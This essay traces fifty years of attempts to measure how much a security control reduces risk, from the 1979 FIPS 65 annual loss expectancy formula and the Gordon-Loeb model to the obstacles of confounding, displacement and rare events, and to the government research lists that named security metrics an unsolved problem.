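# How information security has tried to measure how much a control reduces risk

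## What it means to say that a control reduces risk

Information security protects computers, networks and their data from theft, disruption and misuse. Organisations do this with controls, such as a firewall that blocks unwanted connections, a rule that staff install software updates within a week, or a lock on the server room. Controls cost money and slow people down, so the people paying for them want to know how much they reduce risk. For about fifty years, governments, academics, insurers and security companies have tried to quantify this using official formulas, severity scores for software flaws, product tests and counts of insurance claims. Developers of AI systems now face the same question about their safeguards, which are meant to keep those systems from helping to cause a catastrophe.

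### Controls, threats and losses

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, lists eight definitions of a control in its glossary entry *security control*. Most of them describe "safeguards or countermeasures" that protect a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning that they keep its information secret, its data unaltered and the system running. (Elsewhere in the glossary, NIST treats control, safeguard and countermeasure as synonyms.) Under most of these definitions, a measure counts as a control if someone intended it to protect something, whether or not it does. Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, a page of definitions for students, instead calls a control an action or tool that "removes or reduces a vulnerability", which assumes that the control works, whereas a measurement has to establish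 whether it does.

A threat is a possible source of harm, usually in this field a person or group with the motive and skill to attack. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* has eighteen definitions, ranging from a mistake in computer software to "the inability to withstand adversity". A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, and people can count these mistakes. Susceptibility is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, although some risk models call that "vulnerability" too. As IEEE's *Vulnerability* explains, a flaw leads to harm only if an attacker has a way to reach it and the ability to exploit it, so a firm that repairs a flaw nobody would ever have used has not lowered its risk.

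Loss includes more than stolen money. *Counting the Costs* (Scott, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, sorts the harms of security failures into financial loss, physical harm, system outages, and compromised information. Stolen information is the hardest to price because most of the damage depends on what the thief later does with it.

Risk is typically a function of how much damage an event would do and how likely the event is, according to a NIST definition quoted on the website of ND-ISAC, a body through which US defence companies share threat information. A control reduces risk by the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it, other things equal. Suppose a firm has a 4% chance each year of a breach that would cost it $500,000 on average. Its expected loss is 4% of $500,000, or $20,000 a year. Early official guidance called this kind of product the annual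 loss expectancy. A control that lowers the chance to 2% saves the firm an expected $10,000 a year, before the cost of the control.

### The year that nobody observes

That subtraction needs two numbers, but we can observe only one of them. Suppose that 1,000 firms have a control and 1,000 do not. Over a year, 20 of the firms with the control and 40 of the firms without it suffer a breach. A vendor would call the control 50% effective, since 2% is half of 4%. But that claim depends on how many of the firms with the control would have suffered a breach that year without it, which nobody can know. The vendor is using the other 1,000 firms to estimate that number, and they may be a poor substitute. Each row below fits the counts of 20 and 40 equally well.

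| What lies behind the 20 and the 40 | What the control did |
|---|---|
| Firms with the control are better run, and would have had 20 breaches without it | Nothing |
| Firms with the control attract more attackers, and would have had 80 breaches without it | Cut breaches by 75% |
| Each group would have had 30 breaches, but 10 attackers met the control and went to firms without it | Helped its owners by a third and left the total at 60 |
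| Firms without the control notice only half of their breaches and really had 80; the others notice all of theirs | Cut breaches by 75% |
| Each group had 4 breaches that cost $5 million each; all the other breaches cost $10,000 | Cut breaches by half and losses by about 1% |

Even if the two groups match in every respect, chance also affects the result. With counts this small, the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction runs from about 15% to 71%.

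Governments face the same problem with whole campaigns. Scott describes how US authorities and their allies stepped up operations against ransomware gangs, criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment. Yet in late 2024 Microsoft reported that ransomware attacks on its customers had nearly tripled. Without the operations, attacks might have quadrupled. The operations might also have had no net effect, because the gangs bought new servers and moved on to weaker victims. Or they might have prevented some attacks, but too few to justify their cost. Scott sees no way to tell which of these happened without far better data on the whole system and on the attackers' decisions.

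Medicine gets around the missing year with randomised trials, which assign the treatment by chance so that the two groups otherwise differ only by accident. Security has almost no such trials. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, gathered 18 studies that link controls to real incidents and found no randomised trial among them. They add that two firms that both report having a control may run it very differently, whereas a vaccine comes in a standard dose. They defend the evidence by arguing that correlation backed by technical understanding is still a reliable guide. That seems fair for the direction of an effect, but correlation is a much weaker guide to the size of the effect, which a claim of "50%" specifies.

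### Four obstacles that keep coming back

Serious attacks are rare for any one firm. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covered 2,112 businesses. In the previous twelve months, 43% had noticed some breach or attack, mostly phishing (fraudulent emails and websites). Only 3% had suffered a cyber crime other than phishing, and ransomware had targeted 1%. These percentages are base rates, meaning how often an event happens in a population before anyone considers a particular control. At a base rate of 1%, a control that halves ransomware protects five firms in every thousand each year. A study would need roughly 4,700 firms with the control and 4,700 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that effect. The median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0, while the costliest 5% of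 cases came to £4,000 or more. DSIT has stopped publishing the mean cost because a few huge losses make it unreliable. Expected loss is a mean, so the survey no longer provides the figure needed to calculate risk reduction. The UK's statistics regulator had already complained, in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), that DSIT does not communicate the uncertainty in its estimates clearly enough.

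Attackers also adapt, unlike floods and hardware faults. When a control blocks one route, an attacker may switch to another route or another target, which is called displacement. Scott points out that a drop in incidents in one industry may mean that its defences are working, or that attackers have moved to a different industry and the total hasn't changed. The difference matters little to the firm that bought the control, but a great deal to a government that wants fewer victims overall. Displacement can also make early measurements misleading. While many accounts still have only a password, attackers can avoid the better protected ones, and Scott raises the possibility that stronger logins help the system as a whole only once enough people use them. These are possibilities more than findings, and Scott says nobody knows how attackers adjust when defenders change their habits on a large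 scale.

Confounding occurs when a third factor creates a misleading link between a control and an outcome. Woods and Seymour give an example from data on ransomware victims. Among firms with multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, 69% paid the ransom, compared with 81% of firms without it. A login check doesn't obviously help a firm rebuild its systems after an attack, so the more likely explanation is that well-run firms have both the check and working recovery plans. Confounding can also make a good control look useless. Woods and Seymour write that financial firms invest in the best controls but still fall victim often because more attackers target them. In DSIT's survey, 44% of finance and insurance businesses had noticed a breach or attack, against 43% of all businesses, which is consistent with either strong defences under heavy attack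 or ordinary defences under ordinary attack. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, show that simple statistics can even link more security spending or more diligent updating to more break-ins. When they account for threat and exposure, they find that better security goes with fewer break-ins.

Breach counts are incomplete because some victims don't report breaches and others never discover them. Data theft is easy to miss because a thief who copies data leaves the original in place. Of the UK businesses that identified a breach or attack, 40% reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the organisation. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) gives the FBI's count of cybercrime losses for 2025 as almost $20.9 billion, which leaves out an unknown number of victims. Reported losses can also be too low. Security Point Break (2026) gives the FBI's ransomware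 figures as $32.3 million across more than 3,600 complaints, an average of under $9,000, and relays the bureau's warning that many victims omit downtime and repair costs. If every firm reports only half its breaches, counts of 20 and 40 become 10 and 20, and the ratio between them stays the same. But the comparison becomes misleading when firms with more controls also detect a larger share of their breaches. In the UK survey, 76% of large businesses had a formal plan for responding to incidents, against 21% of the smallest, yet 69% of the large ones reported a breach or attack, against 42% of the smallest. DSIT suspects that small firms miss more of their breaches. Large firms may also be more attractive targets, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

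### Counting outcomes and counting something easier

An outcome measure counts the harm that matters, such as breaches, insurance claims or money lost. A proxy measure counts something easier that is hoped to track outcomes, such as how many software vulnerabilities a firm has repaired or what share of staged attacks a product detects. The distinction is not always clear. Academic studies often count infected devices, Woods and Seymour note, but a security team may clean an infected device before any harm follows, whereas an insurance claim implies a real loss.

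Official bodies have trouble with the distinction too. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, criticised the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy for lacking outcome measures. The White House office in charge of the strategy replied that such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". According to Scott, the auditors themselves suggested counting incident reports and government operations against attackers, neither of which would show whether anyone had suffered less harm.

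Existing figures on outcomes are poor. Scott compares several estimates of losses in 2022. The International Monetary Fund put reported losses worldwide at around $5 billion, but the FBI's figure for the United States alone was $10.3 billion, and a senior White House official spoke of $8.4 trillion worldwide. When Scott wrote, US listed companies had filed nearly two hundred incident reports with the financial regulator, and only seven of those gave a cost.

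So people fall back on proxies, which are plentiful and quick to collect. That is reasonable where someone has checked that the proxy moves with the outcome. For a disaster that has not happened yet, there may be nothing else to count. Scott, who otherwise argues for measuring harm, accepts proxies in that case, such as how heavily an economy depends on a few suppliers. Near misses can also help. The security researcher Dan Geer has described malicious software from 2001 that, with trivial changes, could have blocked emergency calls across the United States. No table of past losses would have included such an outage, and years without one would not have shown that any control was preventing it.

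### Five questions to ask of any figure

1. What number does the method produce? A fall in expected loss, a fall in the count of breaches and a detection rate in a test are different quantities, and any of them can appear in a brochure as "50%".

2. Against which attackers? Woods and Seymour conclude that effectiveness only means something relative to a particular threat. A control may stop criminals who send one email to a million people and barely slow an intelligence service that has chosen its target.

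3. Out of what total? Twenty breaches among 1,000 firms and twenty among 100,000 are very different news. The choice of total can even reverse a trend: when Eric Jardine adjusted cybercrime figures for the growth of the internet in 2015, Scott recounts, most of them improved or at least did not worsen.

4. What observation would prove it wrong? If no count of breaches, however high, could contradict a claim, a buyer has no way to check it.

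5. Who gains from the answer? Eleven of the 18 studies that Woods and Seymour collected came from industry, and a vendor is unlikely to publish a finding that its own product does nothing. An interest in the answer doesn't make the answer false, though. To the surprise of Woods and Seymour, the industry evidence mostly favoured chores such as prompt updating, which are hard for anyone to sell.

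## Annual loss expectancy, the first official method

In July 1978 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to analyse the risks to their computer systems. The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, published a method for doing so in its *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979). The guideline is known as FIPS 65 because it was number 65 in the Bureau's series of Federal Information Processing Standards. The Bureau adapted the procedure, with permission, from Robert Courtney of IBM, a member of the government's task group on computer security. Agencies could use other methods, because the Bureau thought that risk analysis was still evolving and that a compulsory standard would hold it back. Many designers of later risk models treated FIPS 65 as the standard anyway, according to Soo Hoo's *How Much Is Enough?* (2002), which proposed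 a replacement.

### Cost times frequency

An agency first put together a team from computer operations, internal audit, physical security and the departments that owned the data. For each of the agency's data files or applications, the team estimated what it would cost if someone altered, destroyed or disclosed the data, or if the computers stopped working, and how often each of these might happen. Multiplying the cost by the yearly frequency gave the annual loss expectancy (ALE).

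Nobody knew the exact costs or frequencies, so the National Bureau of Standards had teams estimate each on a scale where every step is roughly ten times the one before.

| Index | Damage (i) | Frequency (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | Once in 300 years |
| 2 | $100 | Once in 30 years |
| 3 | $1,000 | Once in 3 years |
| 4 | $10,000 | Once in 100 days |
| 5 | $100,000 | Once in 10 days |
| 6 | $1 million | Once a day |
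| 7 | $10 million | 10 times a day |
| 8 | $100 million | 100 times a day |

An event with damage index i costs 10^i dollars, and an event with frequency index f happens 10^(f−3)/3 times a year. Multiplying the two gives the formula:

ALE = 10^(f+i−3) / 3

Suppose fires that cost $100,000 each (i = 5) break out about once every three years (f = 3). The exponent is 3 + 5 − 3 = 5, so the expected loss is 10⁵ / 3, or about $33,000 a year. The Bureau's lookup table rounds this to $30,000.

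Rounding to the nearest power of ten can change a number by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten), and when cost and frequency both move the same way, their product changes by a factor of about ten. The Bureau argued that rounding did no harm, since it makes no significant difference whether an event costs $110,000 or $145,000. That is true of those two figures, but the table can put two nearly equal risks a hundredfold apart. An event that costs $300,000 and happens once a year has a true expectancy of $300,000. In proportional terms, the nearest values on the scales are $100,000 and once in three years, so the table puts its expectancy at $30,000. An event that costs $320,000 and happens 1.1 times a year has a true expectancy of $352,000, but the nearest values are $1 million and once in 100 days, so the table puts its expectancy at $3 million.

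The estimates could introduce more error than the rounding. In most cases the Bureau accepted an estimate within a factor of ten of the truth, and two errors of that size in the same direction put the product off by a factor of 100. But the table runs from $300 a year to $300 million, so even crude figures can separate the trivial exposures from the enormous ones. The Bureau wanted the first round of figures only for that purpose and told teams to refine them later where it mattered.

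To estimate the frequency of events that had never happened, the National Bureau of Standards recommended common sense. Its example was a payment system in which an employee could secretly redirect cheques to another address. Between 100 and 1,000 people might know of this weakness. Fraud therefore seemed likelier than once in 30 years but rarer than once in ten days, which left two values on the scale: once in three years and once in 100 days. The team should choose once in three years if one or two hundred people knew, and once in 100 days if the number was nearer a thousand or if managers tolerated petty dishonesty. The reasoning is sensible, but the choice changes the ALE tenfold and no record of past fraud supports either value. Intuition also tends to understate the differences between risks. Neugent, Gilligan and colleagues (1985), in *Technology Assessment*, a review that the Bureau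 published, reported that people's perceptions of different risks vary by a factor of less than 30, while experts' measurements of the same risks vary by a factor of a million.

The frequency scale also assumes that thefts, like tornadoes, occur at a steady rate, so it can't account for displacement, in which a thief stopped by one control switches to another target or method. The Bureau had mostly accidents and dishonest employees in mind, and a steady rate is a fair assumption for misplaced tapes or power cuts.

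### What a safeguard saves

Teams calculated the ALE as if the agency had no protective measures. The National Bureau of Standards explained that accounting for existing measures would require "efficacy judgments", which belonged to a later stage. An agency that already had guards, badges and sprinklers therefore started with an estimate of its losses under conditions it had never experienced.

At the later stage, the team drew up a grid that paired threats with possible safeguards. In each cell, it entered the estimated reduction in ALE, the safeguard's yearly cost and the difference between the two. The Bureau's example used two safeguards, A and B, which protect against several of the same threats.

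| | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in ALE | $34,000 | $42,000 | $58,000 |
| Yearly cost | $10,000 | $17,000 | $27,000 |
| Saving after cost | $24,000 | $25,000 | $31,000 |

(The Bureau describes the $31,000 as an "ALE reduction", but it must be the saving after cost, since B alone cuts the ALE by $42,000. The $58,000 follows from that.) If the effects added up, the two safeguards together would save $49,000. They save less because A cannot prevent a loss that B has already prevented. A firm with no protection gains $24,000 from A, but a firm that already has B gains only $6,000. A vendor could truthfully advertise the $24,000 to both. The value of a control depends on which other controls are already in place, and this lesson has outlasted the rest of the guideline.

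But the Bureau postponed judging how much a safeguard cuts the loss, and never gave a procedure for estimating it. In the example, both A and B cut the loss from the most serious threat by $20,000 a year, but the Bureau didn't explain where that number came from. It said only that great precision was unnecessary, although B beats A by just $1,000 in the example and the underlying losses could be off by a factor of ten.

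The method worked best where the decision was easy. In a National Bureau of Standards case study of a fictional agency, top managers' planning files were online throughout working hours, though staff seldom used them. Making the files available only at scheduled times, on a separate processor, would remove an exposure of several million dollars for little more than the cost of reviewing the system. The change would be worthwhile even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten or even 100. The team might have missed the files if it hadn't gone through the agency's data one application at a time.

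### Daily losses and rare disasters

A loss of $1,000 every day and a loss of $100 million once in 300 years have the same ALE. The formula gives about $333,000 for both, which the table rounds to $300,000. Soo Hoo considers this the metric's main drawback, because an organisation may tolerate the frequent small losses while the rare large one could be catastrophic.

Whether the average misleads depends on who bears the loss. The federal government can absorb a $100 million loss, and if it faces hundreds of independent risks of that size, its yearly losses will come fairly close to the average. A company with $50 million in the bank would not survive such a loss, so it has good reason to pay more than $333,000 a year to avoid it. A manager cannot tell from an ALE of $300,000 which of these situations applies. Soo Hoo instead defines risk as a list of possible outcomes, each with its own likelihood,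 so the disastrous loss still appears in the assessment.

The estimate is also easier to check for the daily loss than for the disaster. If a safeguard halves the daily loss, the accounts will show it within weeks, but halving the chance of the disaster may never have a visible effect. An organisation that faces a disaster once in 300 years has about a 90% chance of going 30 years without one. If the true rate is once in 100 years, which would triple the ALE, the chance is still 74%. Thirty years of records can therefore barely distinguish the two rates, and they are even less useful for judging whether a safeguard changed the rate.

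Courtney's answer was to worry less about such events. Neugent and colleagues quote a 1974 paper in which he complained of the "very natural, human tendency" to consider things that have never been known to happen. He argued that security staff should save their concern for events probable enough to justify the expense, and sometimes plan to recover from them instead of preventing them. This is good advice for a data centre with a limited budget, but it fails when recovery is impossible, or when nothing has happened yet only because the technology is new.

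### Why the government gave it up

Neugent and colleagues credited FIPS 65 with using available data well and producing results that managers could easily interpret, but it was one of the methods that demanded a great deal of time, expertise or both. Their harsher criticisms applied to every method. No body of research supported the assumptions they all had to make about how often threats occur and how controls interact, and none dealt adequately with risks that depend on one another. There was also little evidence on whether any of the methods had worked, partly because organisations kept their findings secret and partly because the methods included no test of success or failure. The Bureau had contributed to the secrecy in 1979, when it told agencies to treat every worksheet as highly sensitive. That was prudent for each agency, but it prevented anyone from pooling the estimates and comparing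 them with what later happened.

Practitioners had been arguing about the method all along. Slayton's *Measuring Risk* (2015) is a history of these disputes in the 1970s and 1980s. It finds that regulators valued risk analysis because they associated it with objectivity, control and efficiency, while practitioners questioned the final figure. Soo Hoo's longer report of 2000, also called *How Much Is Enough?*, describes the result as an endless round of assessment, disagreement and gridlock. Consultants and agencies then turned to methods without numbers, which organisations found easier to adopt.

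The Office of Management and Budget, which had demanded risk analyses in 1978, dropped the requirement for formal ones in *Management of Federal Information Resources* (1996). It explained that agencies had spent substantial resources on complex analyses "with limited tangible benefit" to security. It said they should instead assess risks in general terms and focus on managing them. Some commenters on the draft agreed that formal analyses were not worth the cost. Others objected that security measures chosen without an analysis would be ineffective, or that without one they would struggle to convince senior managers of the need for security. The last objection shows that security staff had an interest in a large ALE, which helped them win a budget whether or not it was accurate.

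NIST had already withdrawn FIPS 65 by then, on 25 August 1995, according to its *Withdrawn FIPS Listed by Number* (2016). It withdrew guidelines on choosing data-entry equipment and on measuring remote batch computing the same day, so the withdrawal may have been more housekeeping than a judgment on the method. FIPS 31, an older guideline on physical security and risk management, lasted until February 2005.

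Much official advice replaced dollar figures with ratings of high, medium and low. In the NIST bulletin *Risk Management Guidance for Information Technology Systems*, Hash (2002) acknowledges that numbers have the major advantage of being directly usable in a cost-benefit comparison. But unless the underlying measurements are comprehensive, consistent, accurate and relevant, Hash sees little or no gain over ratings, because someone still has to interpret the numbers subjectively.

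Ratings avoid false precision, but they cannot show how much a control reduces risk. Suppose that "high" means an expected loss of more than $1 million a year. A control that cuts the loss from $50 million to $2 million leaves the rating at high, while one that cuts it from $1.1 million to $900,000 lowers the rating to medium. A manager who looks only at the ratings would buy the second control, even though the first prevents 240 times as much loss.

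### A model that assumes the missing number

In 2002, while NIST was recommending ratings, the business scholars Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a mathematical model of how much a firm should spend on security. It became one of the best-known models in the economics of information security. Like FIPS 65, it starts from probability times loss, but it adds a curve for the effect of spending.

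Let v be the firm's susceptibility if it spends nothing more. Let L be the loss from a successful attack, allowing for how likely an attack is in the first place, and let S(z, v) be the probability of success that remains after the firm spends an amount z. Gordon and Loeb assumed that S falls as spending rises, that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, and that enough money can bring S as close to zero as the firm likes. The firm's net gain is then

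(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

and it should go on spending until the last dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar. For S they offered two formulas as examples. One of them is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β describe how productive the spending is.

The firm in the earlier example has a 4% chance each year of a $500,000 breach, and so an expected loss of $20,000. Assume that it faces one attack a year and, for simplicity, that β is 1. If spending $5,000 would halve the attack's chance of success, α is 1/5,000 and the best amount to spend under the model is $5,000. That saves an expected $10,000, so the firm ends up $5,000 better off. If halving the chance would take $20,000, the best amount to spend is nothing. Only α differs between the two cases, and it represents how well the controls work, which the firm does not know.

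The model's most quoted result is that a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of its expected loss on protection. Gordon and Loeb proved this for their two formulas, but other formulas that meet the same three assumptions can justify spending up to half of the expected loss. The model is useful for showing that a firm should not always spend the most on its weakest systems, since protecting them may cost more than it is worth. It uses no breach records and cannot serve as evidence that a control works.

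### The case for a rough estimate

People who refuse to put a number on a risk still have to decide what to do about it. An agency that pays nothing for a backup computer centre implicitly assumes that long outages are rare or cheap. Soo Hoo argues that a risk model should make such assumptions explicit, so that managers can see what their decisions depend on. American courts already reason in a similar way. In a 1947 negligence case, Judge Learned Hand held that a defendant is at fault if the cost of a precaution was less than the probability of an injury multiplied by its gravity. A firm that has lost other people's data may have to defend its choices in those terms, and Soo Hoo saw this as a reason to collect the figures beforehand.

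Soo Hoo proposed decision analysis as a way to keep the numbers while showing how uncertain they are. The method breaks a problem into the available choices, the uncertain quantities and the decision-maker's preferences. Analysts draw a simple diagram of how these affect one another and assign probabilities to a range of values for each uncertain quantity. They then check which uncertainties could change the decision, and gather more data or add detail only for those. For the fire in the earlier example, a manager would see a range such as "between $3,000 and $300,000 a year" instead of $30,000. If a sprinkler system is worth buying at every value in that range, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If the answer changes at $20,000, the manager knows which figure to investigate.

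When Soo Hoo tried this on publicly available data, the model justified only the cheapest additional safeguards, which suggested that organisations that had neglected computer security might have been right to do so. Soo Hoo called this conclusion "very weak", because the data were anecdotal and, many experts believed, understated both the number of computer crimes and the damage. Since the data probably led the model to underestimate losses, the result is better read as a minimum for sensible spending than as an estimate of it. Still, a sceptic could see which inputs to dispute, which is harder with a rating of "medium". Soo Hoo expected insurers' claims records to provide better inputs in time.

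Critics reply that writing down a guess does not improve it. Schneier on Security's *ANSI Cyberrisk Calculation Guide* (2008) is a blog post about a newer guide to calculating the financial cost of cyber risk. One commenter, who co-wrote the book *The New School of Information Security*, said that people make up the numbers, "like we've been doing for 30 years", and that the field has something between no data and awful data on both the size and the probability of losses. Defenders tend to choose examples from fields with good data. Network World's *ALEatory ALE* (2006), a column that calls the ALE one of the most important tools of quantitative risk management, uses the example of a life insurer. If a customer has a 0.5% chance of dying in the coming year, a million-dollar policy has an expected cost of $5,000. The insurer gets the 0.5% from the deaths of many similar people, but no security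 team has a comparable table for the theft of its customer database.

The argument for explicit estimates therefore depends on teams comparing them with later losses and correcting them. If they do, even a bad first guess is worth having. Slayton draws a similar conclusion from the history, that risk management was most valuable when accounting for risks helped an organisation learn, not because the final figure was accurate. But organisations were often tempted to fill in the forms without learning from the exercise.

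The ALE has outlasted its official guideline by three decades. Rich (2010) noted in *FireStarter*, a post on the website of the security research firm Securosis, that most textbooks still taught it, usually as the loss from a single event times the number of events per year. Courses for the CISSP, a widely held security certificate, also teach it that way. FAIR, the best-known successor, breaks both factors into smaller parts. Rich considered the ALE worthless for most of information security because nobody can measure the value of information, but he thought it worked well for things like lost laptops. A company that loses 40 laptops a year at $1,500 each has an ALE of $60,000. It can introduce a rule about leaving laptops in cars and count the losses again a year later.

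## Government lists that named security measurement an unsolved problem

In 1996, the year the Office of Management and Budget stopped requiring formal risk analyses, US agencies that pay for security research formed the INFOSEC Research Council. Its members included the CIA, the Department of Defense and NIST. The council drew up a list of "hard problems" to guide its members' spending, which included how to measure security. Official bodies have continued to include that problem on such lists, most recently in 2025.

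### The same question from 1999 to 2025

Work on the first list began in 1997, and the INFOSEC Research Council released it in 1999, according to the council's later *Hard Problem List* (2005). "Metrics for Security" was the last of the first list's twelve problems. *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, dates the first list to 1995. That is too early, because the council did not exist until 1996, according to *Infosec Research Council Hard Problems List*, a presentation by Maughan (2006), a Homeland Security official.

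In November 2003 the Computing Research Association, which represents academic, industrial and government research organisations, gathered fifty computer scientists in Virginia to choose goals for the field. DeMillo and Spafford (2024), who chaired the meeting, write in *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20* that each goal was supposed to have a deadline and a test of success. One goal in the association's report, *Four Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing*, was to develop within ten years a way to quantify computer risks that was "at least as effective as quantitative financial risk management". Firms were deciding how much to spend on security by comparing the cost with the losses it should prevent, but that comparison is worthless unless somebody knows that more spending buys more security.

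The INFOSEC Research Council endorsed the ten-year goal in 2005 and listed questions that executives could not answer, including how secure their organisation was, whether its security had improved over the last year, and how it compared with its peers. Another was what "marginal change in our security" would result from a new tool or practice, which is close to what this field means by risk reduction.

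The Department of Homeland Security's *A Roadmap for Cybersecurity Research* (2009) repeated these questions almost word for word and added a few, such as how much security is enough. But it set no deadline for answering them. One long-term "stretch objective" was data good enough for insurers to price the risk. A few months earlier, *Directions in Security Metrics Research*, by the NIST researcher Jansen (2009), had been more pessimistic. Jansen found that four major schemes for evaluating security had each had only limited success, and thought parts of the problem were probably unsolvable.

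The next list defined the problem more narrowly. The National Security Agency was funding research centres at three universities, and their leaders chose five problems to work on. In *Science of Security Hard Problems*, Nicol, Sanders and colleagues (2012) asked for metrics that could predict or confirm that a system keeps "a given set of security properties" in a given context. One such property might be that nobody outside the finance department can read the payroll file. Researchers can test a claim like that, but a firm can't work out from it how much money the protection will save.

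In 2025 the National Academies put "risk assessment and trust" first among ten problems. They found few security metrics that predict anything reliably and repeatably, whereas engineers can predict a rope's strength from a model and check the prediction by pulling the rope until it breaks. The emphasis had moved to buyers, who must decide whether to trust a product they can't see inside.

In 2023, DeMillo and Spafford asked the people who set the 2003 goals to grade the results, and many first answered that "not a single challenge was met". The goal on measuring risk received an "Incomplete", according to Georgia Tech's *Pass or Fail?*, because customers still do not know how much protection they get for each dollar.

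### Secure parts, insecure whole

The security of a large system cannot be measured just by measuring its parts and combining the results. Jansen explains that two systems that are each secure can become insecure when someone connects them, which researchers call the composition problem. Suppose an online shop shows the last four digits of a customer's payment card to anyone who knows the customer's name and address. Those digits are not enough to buy anything. Suppose also that an email provider accepts them as proof of identity when a customer forgets a password. A stranger can then get the digits from the shop and use them to take over the email account, although neither company's own tests would have found a fault.

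The number of possible pairwise interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs, and 300 components form 44,850. A typical web application may have hundreds of components, and some flaws appear only when three or more of them interact.

Adding a part that is secure by itself can make the whole system less secure, so combining parts can do more harm than the overlap between safeguards described in the 1979 federal guideline.

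Researchers have solved the problem for some properties. Languages such as Java are designed to stop a program from treating one type of data as another, and if every component has this guarantee, so does the finished program. Nicol and colleagues recall that people once doubted this was feasible. But they estimate that there are hundreds of such properties, each of which may need its own solution. The shop and the email provider could still let the stranger in even if both wrote flawless Java.

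### One flaw, many victims

The INFOSEC Research Council endorsed the ten-year goal but warned that financial models mostly deal with quantities that change smoothly, while security can disappear all at once. A rope with one broken strand is slightly weaker, but a program with one wrong bit may have no protection at all. The council also dismissed the idea that a system could be "n percent secure". A system that seems 99% secure can drop to 0% as soon as somebody publishes a way to break in.

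The Department of Homeland Security had the same difficulty when it considered defining security as the probability that a system under attack will do its job for a given period. That probability may look high in the morning and be close to zero by the afternoon, even though nobody has changed the system. This is why Jansen regards most security ratings as lagging indicators, which show a weakness only after it has existed for some time.

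This objection is strong against rating a single system by inspecting its design, but much weaker against counting what happens to many systems. A burglar who knows the right trick can open a certain lock in seconds, but an insurer can still compare how often houses with and without that lock are burgled. Likewise, a year's count of breaches includes the days before and after someone published an attack.

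Counting works less well when one flaw affects everyone at once. Engineers usually assume that failures are independent, but *Four Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing* points out that failures in networks are not. If ten servers each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10²⁰ if the failures are independent, but it could be close to 1% if all ten run the same flawed program. Financial risk management turned out to be a poor benchmark for this kind of risk, because in 2008 mortgage defaults that many banks' models had treated as largely separate happened together.

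Attackers and users also react to controls. Besides displacement and confounding, the council mentioned that protected people may take more risks, as some claim drivers do when they wear seat belts. Even a simple count can be hard to interpret. Jansen notes that if antivirus software catches more viruses this month, attacks may have increased, the software may have improved, or another defence that should have stopped the viruses earlier may have failed.

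### Bellovin and Jaquith at MetriCon

Forty-four people met in Vancouver on 1 August 2006 for MetriCon, a workshop on security metrics. It opened with two opposing talks, which Geer summarised in *MetriCon 1.0*. Andrew Jaquith of the research firm Yankee Group argued that "Metrics Are Nifty", and Steve Bellovin of Columbia University, who had reviewed a draft of the council's 2005 list, argued that "Metrics Are Too Hard".

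Jaquith argued that security, like other fields, needs numbers to manage by. A good metric should be cheap to gather, consistently measured, expressed as a number with a unit, and meaningful in its context. Jaquith wanted people to start measuring something, "for Heaven's sake", while conceding that measurements would eventually need a theory to explain them.

Bellovin replied that nothing in existing software could be measured in the way that mattered. A building code can state how strong a wall must be, but software is brittle, and an attacker needs only one bug to get through each layer of defense. Extra layers help less than people hope, because the attacker's effort grows only in proportion to their number. If one layer takes a month to break, five layers take about five months. By contrast, each bit added to an encryption key doubles the work of guessing it. Bellovin expected useful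 measurement to remain impossible until programs could repair themselves, and challenged the audience to show a metric that would help.

Several people in the audience thought this argument went too far. Shawn Butler, a consultant, asked why anyone should bother with security if measuring it was hopeless. Another participant suggested settling for comparisons such as "this is safer than that". Bellovin's argument allows such comparisons, since a system that takes five months to break requires more work than one that takes a month, and a criminal with easier targets may not spend five months. The Department of Homeland Security later suggested watching the price of attacks for this reason. If a working attack on a widely used system becomes more expensive, the system may have become harder to break, although it may also have become more valuable to attackers.

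In a paper discussed at the workshop that evening, Ozment and Schechter made a comparison of this kind using years of vulnerability reports for OpenBSD, a free operating system. They estimated that reports of flaws in its original code had slowed from about one every 20 days to one every 42. That is decent evidence that the old code had improved, if people were still looking for flaws as hard as before, but it does not show whether any user suffered less harm.

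Later in the day, Geer and Bob Blakley, an analyst at the Burton Group, agreed on a deeper objection, that no probability distribution describes "a sentient opponent". Blakley proposed using game theory instead to work out what each side wants and how it will respond to the other. But people can be statistically predictable in large numbers. Another speaker, Bryan Ware, pointed to credit scores, which predict repayment well enough for lenders to make instant decisions. Lenders have records of millions of loans, and most borrowers are not trying to defeat the score. Mass email fraud also leaves a large statistical record, but Geer and Blakley's objection holds for a single spying operation against one ministry, which leaves no such record.

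### Impossible, unrewarded or short of data

The lists are weak evidence that measuring security is impossible, even though the problem stayed on them for 26 years. The INFOSEC Research Council included only problems that it expected to stay unsolved for five to ten years without a concerted research effort, so it must have thought that research could help. The lists also did not come from independent groups. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI attended the 2003 conference, reviewed the 2005 list and helped to produce the 2009 roadmap. Jansen cited the 2005 list as evidence that measurement was a "tough problem, not to be underestimated", and Nicol and colleagues repeated that phrase three years later. Most of these people also funded or carried out security research, so they had an interest in calling the problem both difficult and important.

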